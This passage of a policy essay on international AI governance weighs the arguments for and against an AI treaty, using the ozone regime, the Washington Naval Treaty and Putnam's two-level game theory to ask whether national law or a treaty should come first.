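Nuclear inspections still offer practical lessons. Iraq showed that auditing declared sites is not enough, so an AI treaty should give inspectors the right to look for undeclared ones from the start. The treaty could also make an unregistered data centre a violation in itself, as the American plan of 1946 would have done for national enrichment plants, so inspectors would not have to show that a model was dangerous. Ansari draws the lesson that AI hardware would need to meet the same standard of proof as an IAEA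 seal, which shows that somebody has opened a container of uranium but cannot stop them from taking it. Meeting that standard is much easier than making a chip that no government could tamper with.

### The case against a treaty

Koonin's objection to verification is based on how easily different technologies can be detected. He considers nuclear weapons the easiest to detect and AI the hardest, with biological weapons in between. A state developing biological weapons might reveal itself by ordering suspicious DNA or vaccinating its own population. But training a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster, he writes, looks just like weather forecasting.

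That example shows the limits of his argument as well as its strength. By the usual rule of thumb, the operations needed for training are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the data. Meta's Llama 3, which has a version of this size, learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

That is about a sixteenth of a 10²⁶ limit, so the treaty would not cover such a model. The largest runs are much easier to detect. But Koonin will also be right about the danger once better algorithms let a model of that size do what only the largest can do now. A treaty might therefore delay the danger by a few years, which would be useful mainly if governments and developers used the time to improve safeguards.

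His second objection is that states keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice. Climate treaties have repeatedly fallen short of their aims, and the temptation to break an AI treaty would be greater because AI offers military power as well as wealth. Open societies would comply visibly, while secretive ones could in effect choose whether to comply, so the treaty would restrain only the more responsible countries.

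This argument is good against a treaty without inspections but weaker against one with them, because a state that fears secret cheating has the most to gain from the right to inspect. Self-interest can also favour restraint if a government fears the technology and expects its rival to pause when it does. Koonin treats the advantages of leading in AI as decisive, but he gives little weight to the possibility that the leader will have the first disaster.

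Koonin's third objection is that limits on AI could delay better cancer diagnosis, new medicines and economic growth, whereas few people lost anything when their country gave up nuclear weapons. He expects doctors, farmers and software developers to press governments until they abandon the limits. A rule covering only the largest training runs would reduce this pressure, because it would leave existing models and most specialised ones alone. Some pressure would remain, because some of the benefits may come from the models that the treaty delays.

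Other sceptics doubt that China would enforce a treaty against its own companies. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that China's AI rules look strict but do little to protect the public, because officials want the industry to grow. China's record on a related promise is also discouraging. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets. Security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

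China has responded better when outsiders could measure a violation. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol, were rising again, and stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The government promised a crackdown, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level. An AI treaty would have to create its own ways to measure compliance, because training a model doesn't release a gas that foreign stations could detect. Chinese officials also have reason to doubt that the United States would keep to a treaty, because it abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying.

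Koonin does recommend some narrow agreements, on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, AI that designs biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. His model is the screening of DNA orders, where the harmful use is distinct and a few companies can check for it. Some of his colleagues at the Hoover Institution want to go further. The historian Niall Ferguson, for instance, favours a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control.

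States may find narrow bans easier to accept because they would give up little by signing them. Checking compliance could be harder than detecting a large data centre, since one with 29,000 chips is visible from space. DNA companies can examine the orders they receive, but no inspector can see what a military laboratory asks a model that it runs on its own computers.

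## Should national law or a treaty come first?

People who work on AI governance disagree about whether national law or a treaty should come first. A government can pass national laws and join a treaty later, or join a treaty and then pass stricter laws.

Supporters of an early treaty argue that states find it easier to agree before their companies and armed forces depend on a technology. They also doubt that national rules can last if a rival country ignores them. Some therefore want governments to set up institutions, or at least make conditional commitments, before the most powerful AI systems exist. One proposal is modelled on Intelsat, an organisation through which states began sharing communications satellites in 1964.

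Supporters of national law reply that a government can't reliably promise other countries rules it can't enforce at home. A country that already licenses AI developers also knows what licensing costs and which tests are useful, while treaty negotiators without that experience would have to guess.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that it is nearly impossible to build meaningful AI institutions in advance. The United States can regulate its own developers, so it needs little from other countries. Inspections would expose secrets that both it and China guard closely. Governments also change their minds about AI faster than they can negotiate. Leicht's example is the EU AI Act, which began as a technical law on consumer markets and almost failed once AI became politically important. He expects agreements to be narrow and to follow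 a shock, such as a cyberattack or a ruinous arms race. His argument supports delaying treaties more than it supports any particular national law. Chatham House similarly thinks a lasting system may emerge only in a crisis, when doing nothing would be worse for governments than coordinating.

Others would accept a mixture of partial rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* calls incompatible national rules the new reality and predicts that governance will develop where people use AI, such as in banks and drug laboratories. However, the essay covers AI adoption but not chips or data centres. To govern dangerous models, this approach would also need links between the partial rules, such as shared definitions and exchanges of incident reports.

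The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a good test of these views because an important national ban came before it and stricter national laws came after.

### The American aerosol ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how consumers moved faster than the federal government. In 1975 the household products company Johnson Wax said it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required labels on them. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs as aerosol propellants nationwide, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's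 chronology, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

European governments rejected the American approach, and European companies continued to sell CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban. By the mid-1980s, CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had grown by more than aerosol use had fallen. The EPA had proposed wider limits in 1980, but the proposal stalled under President Reagan, and scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which customers would not buy while CFCs were cheaper.

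In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists did not yet agree on the cause.

DuPont changed its position in 1986. Its scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer, and industry leaders believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless they acted. The company also saw a commercial opportunity, because CFCs had become a low-profit product, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few large companies could make them. DuPont preferred an international agreement to faster cuts under American law, provided that its European competitors gained no advantage. European producers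 reluctantly accepted a limit, but only one that allowed some growth.

### What the treaty added

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) froze each member's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then required cuts of 20% from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. To take effect, the treaty needed at least 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

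One country's restrictions on CFC trade would have put much less pressure on other countries than the Montreal Protocol did, because those countries could have traded with everyone else. The treaty required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later to stop importing products that contained them. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it kept to the treaty's limits. The treaty also discouraged exports to non-members by changing how members counted consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 normally recorded consumption of 70 tonnes. From 1993, it had to record 100 if the exported 30 went to non-members.

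Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay the limits by ten years. The treaty promised them help but created no fund, and China and India did not join at first. Rich countries consumed more than 80% of CFCs, so poorer countries objected to paying for a problem they had not caused. In London in 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund, and both countries joined within two years. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that in November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

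The treaty also let a two-thirds majority tighten its limits for every member. At first that majority had to represent at least half of the members' consumption, so rich countries could control the decision until the members changed this rule in 1990. In 1992, after new data showed the damage was worse than expected, the members brought forward the end of CFC production in developed countries to 1996, according to the EPA.

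| | What national law contributed | What the treaty added |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The 1978 ban, which showed that most sprays did not need CFCs | Common limits that also applied to European producers |
| Trade | Customs rules in each country | A joint ban on trade with outsiders |
| Money | Each government's contribution | A shared fund for poorer countries |
| Revision | Stricter deadlines, such as the American one of 1995 | New limits that bind every member |
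| Enforcement | Regulations and penalties for companies | Comparable data and a procedure for countries that miss their targets |

### What the ozone case supports

World production kept growing despite the American ban, which supports the case for a treaty. But American law also helped to make the treaty possible, because DuPont feared further American laws. The order was a national ban, a weak convention, a treaty with moderate limits, national rules to carry it out, and then stricter limits.

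The ozone hole also fits Leicht's view that agreement follows a shock. Maxwell and Briscoe call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". But governments had adopted the Vienna Convention before they knew about the hole, so they already had a forum and a legal basis for a protocol. They needed only about two more years to agree on limits.

Acting first can also put a country at a disadvantage in a later treaty. Suppose two countries each used 100 tonnes of a chemical in 1974. One cut its use to 60 tonnes by 1986, and the other changed nothing. A treaty that halves 1986 levels would leave the first with 30 tonnes and the second with 50. The United States faced this problem because it had already given up most aerosol uses, which were the easiest to replace. Some European countries could meet the early limits just by doing the same. Treaties can avoid the problem by using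 an earlier baseline or the same limit per person. If they don't, a government that expects negotiations has a reason to delay its own law.

Ozone was an unusually favourable case. A handful of companies made most CFCs, they expected to profit from the substitutes, and the chemicals were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate policy would not have these advantages. Frontier AI also has few leading producers, and a company with better safeguards than its rivals might gain from strict rules. But no company has a substitute for frontier AI that can do the same work without the danger.

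### A treaty after an arms race

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan continued to build larger and more expensive battleships. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy. One stated aim was to reduce "the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Members had to scrap many ships and stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty also limited total aircraft carrier tonnage. The U.S. Naval Institute describes ninety days of hard bargaining, in which Britain and Japan welcomed the pause but resisted the ratio. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the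 head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a smaller American fleet would be less of a threat in the Pacific.

Leicht uses the treaty as evidence that agreements depend on timing. The arms race had been expensive for years, but a deal became possible only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. It also helped that battleships were easy to count and that a navy with too many could scrap the extras.

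The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and it left two years later (UK Parliament). At a conference in 1935 and 1936, Japan demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and the talks failed. In 1938 it refused to confirm that its new battleships were within the size limits, and the remaining efforts at naval arms control collapsed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*.

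The treaty limited battleships for about fourteen years, a substantial achievement for an agreement that came late. Nobody could repeat that achievement with a technology that states can't count or get rid of once they have built it.

### Two negotiations at once

The 1930 naval treaty was controversial in Japan, where the military claimed a special role in approving it. An ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed the treaty through, and Hamaguchi died of the wound the following year.

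*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiations as two-level games. A government bargains with other governments at one level and with its own legislature, officials and interest groups at the other. In Putnam's terms, a country's "win-set" is the set of agreements that its domestic groups would approve. Two countries can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

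Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how large a cut a treaty should require. A's president can get a majority of the legislature to approve any cut up to 40%, and B will accept nothing below 30%. They can agree on a cut between 30% and 40% if a majority is enough. But if A's constitution requires two thirds of the votes, the president may get approval only for cuts up to 25%, which would make a deal impossible.

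A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If B would accept 20%, the two-thirds rule would limit the deal to between 20% and 25%, and A would avoid a larger cut. During talks on the Panama Canal in the 1970s, American officials repeatedly told Panama that 67 senators would have to accept the result.

Putnam also used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government breaks a promise because it can't get approval at home, rather than by choice. In trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of calculating customs duties, but Congress refused to approve the change. Other governments may hesitate to make concessions if they expect this. Passing national law first reduces this risk, because it shows that the legislature will support the policy.

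An international agreement can also make national law possible. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. Some of his officials already wanted this but faced strong opposition in Congress and the White House. The promise strengthened their case, and Carter began to remove oil price controls in 1979. Germany and Japan were similarly divided over their own promises to stimulate their economies. Putnam concluded that foreign pressure was necessary for these changes but would have failed without support inside each country.

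### The Senate and executive agreements

Because the US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote, 34 of its 100 members can block one. According to a US government summary, *Montreal protocol 1987*, the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988, when most of American industry supported it. Having a national law first does not guarantee Senate approval. The UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities drew heavily on American law, but it failed in the Senate in 2012 with 61 votes for and 38 against, five votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

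Passing a national law first worked better for the Montreal Protocol's 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. In December 2020 the US Congress passed a law with a similar timetable for cutting them, and in 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. By then American companies had to meet the limits under national law, and the amendment would protect their access to foreign markets.

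Presidents sometimes have to back other policies to win votes for a treaty. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) finds that presidents with a reputation for favouring disarmament are less credible when they ask for weapons cuts, but can overcome this by winning the support of well-informed legislators. In 2010, for instance, President Obama backed about $85 billion of spending on nuclear weapons facilities over ten years while he sought votes for the New START treaty with Russia. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

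Presidents can often avoid the two-thirds rule with an executive agreement. Such an agreement binds the United States under international law but rests on an existing statute, approval by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, or the president's own powers. More than 90% of the country's international agreements since the Second World War have taken this form. A president can also make a political commitment that is not legally binding, as Obama did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

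These agreements need fewer supporters, which makes them easier to make and to abandon. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote. Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump withdrew again. Senate approval offers limited protection, since presidents have also left Senate-approved treaties without asking the Senate, including a missile treaty with Russia in 2019. National legislation may be the best safeguard, because a president who leaves an agreement can't repeal the law that carries it out.

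### When waiting is dangerous

Waiting gives governments time to learn, but is a poor choice if the harm is permanent. Ozone damage was serious but largely reversible. The WMO, the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO 2026). At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010.

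The ozone layer is recovering slowly because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that space debris and emissions of chemicals used to make other products could delay full recovery towards the 2070s, almost a hundred years after Molina and Rowland's warning. An engineered pathogen that spread around the world, or the published weights of a dangerous AI model, might be impossible to recall.

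The best order also depends on whether governments can improve an early agreement. Suppose a technology has a 3% chance per year of causing a permanent disaster. An early treaty would cut this to 2%. If governments waited five years to learn more, they could write one that cut it to 0.5%.

| Order | Annual risk, years 1–5 | Annual risk, years 6–25 | Chance of disaster in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
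| Wait, then agree on the better treaty | 3% | 0.5% | 22% |
| Early treaty that nobody can improve | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| Early treaty, improved after five years | 2% | 0.5% | 18% |

Waiting is better than being stuck with a weak treaty, but an early treaty that governments can revise, such as the Montreal Protocol, is better than either. A weak treaty might also reduce the pressure for a better one, as critics of AI summit declarations fear.

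The rapid spread of technology is another reason to act early. If two states can build a dangerous technology today and the number doubles every two years, a treaty that takes six years to negotiate will have to include 16 states, compared with about three if it takes one year. AI capabilities could spread at least this quickly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.

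The best time to agree may therefore be the short period when only one or two states have a technology, but states can easily miss it, as they did when the Baruch Plan failed in 1946. States have had more success limiting weapons that neither side valued highly. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had stationed them there, but missiles on land and in submarines already did the same job better. Early agreement may be easiest for capabilities that no leading state yet considers essential.

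### Trigger clauses

Governments can also prepare rules in advance by including a trigger clause in a national law, which brings a rule into force when a specified event occurs. Legislators may accept such a rule more readily because its burdens come later and only if the danger proves real.

American ozone policy included several such conditions. In 1975 a federal task force recommended restricting CFCs if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its concerns. The academy broadly did so in 1976, and the aerosol ban followed in 1978. DuPont also pledged in 1975 to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat, but the company decided for itself when the evidence was good enough. It announced its phase-out in March 1988.

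Congress added a trigger to the Clean Air Act in 1977. The EPA had to propose rules if, in its administrator's judgment, a substance could reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and endanger public health. The agency did nothing for several years, so an environmental group sued it in 1984, and the EPA settled by agreeing to decide by 1987. This was part of the threat of American regulation that worried DuPont. A trigger therefore works better if an independent body decides whether the condition has been met and a court can enforce the result.

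A trigger can also depend on other countries. The EU promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never judged that this condition had been met, so it kept the lower target. An AI law could work the same way, for example by requiring licences for the largest training runs once other named countries adopted equivalent rules. The conditions would have to be precise, because a government that no longer wanted the rule could otherwise claim that other countries had not done enough.

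### Draft agreements

Leicht recommends that experts keep workable proposals "in the drawer" for a crisis. He wants these proposals to be narrow, to use the language of the officials who would apply them, and to consist of parts that leaders can accept separately. He also suggests explaining AI to governments that might mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. He fears that without such preparation, leaders will repeat the mistakes of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators sidelined expert advice because it did not suit the public mood.

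Nuclear safety is one case where a draft was ready in time. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on what a country should tell others after a release of radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. That summer, experts used the guidelines to draft a convention on early notification in less than four weeks. Governments adopted it in September, and it entered into force in October.

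States agreed on the convention quickly, partly because it requires little of them. They must report serious accidents but don't have to make their reactors safer, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Governments could prepare a similar agreement on AI incidents now, using definitions and deadlines from existing laws in the EU and the United States. They would still have to decide whether it covered military systems.
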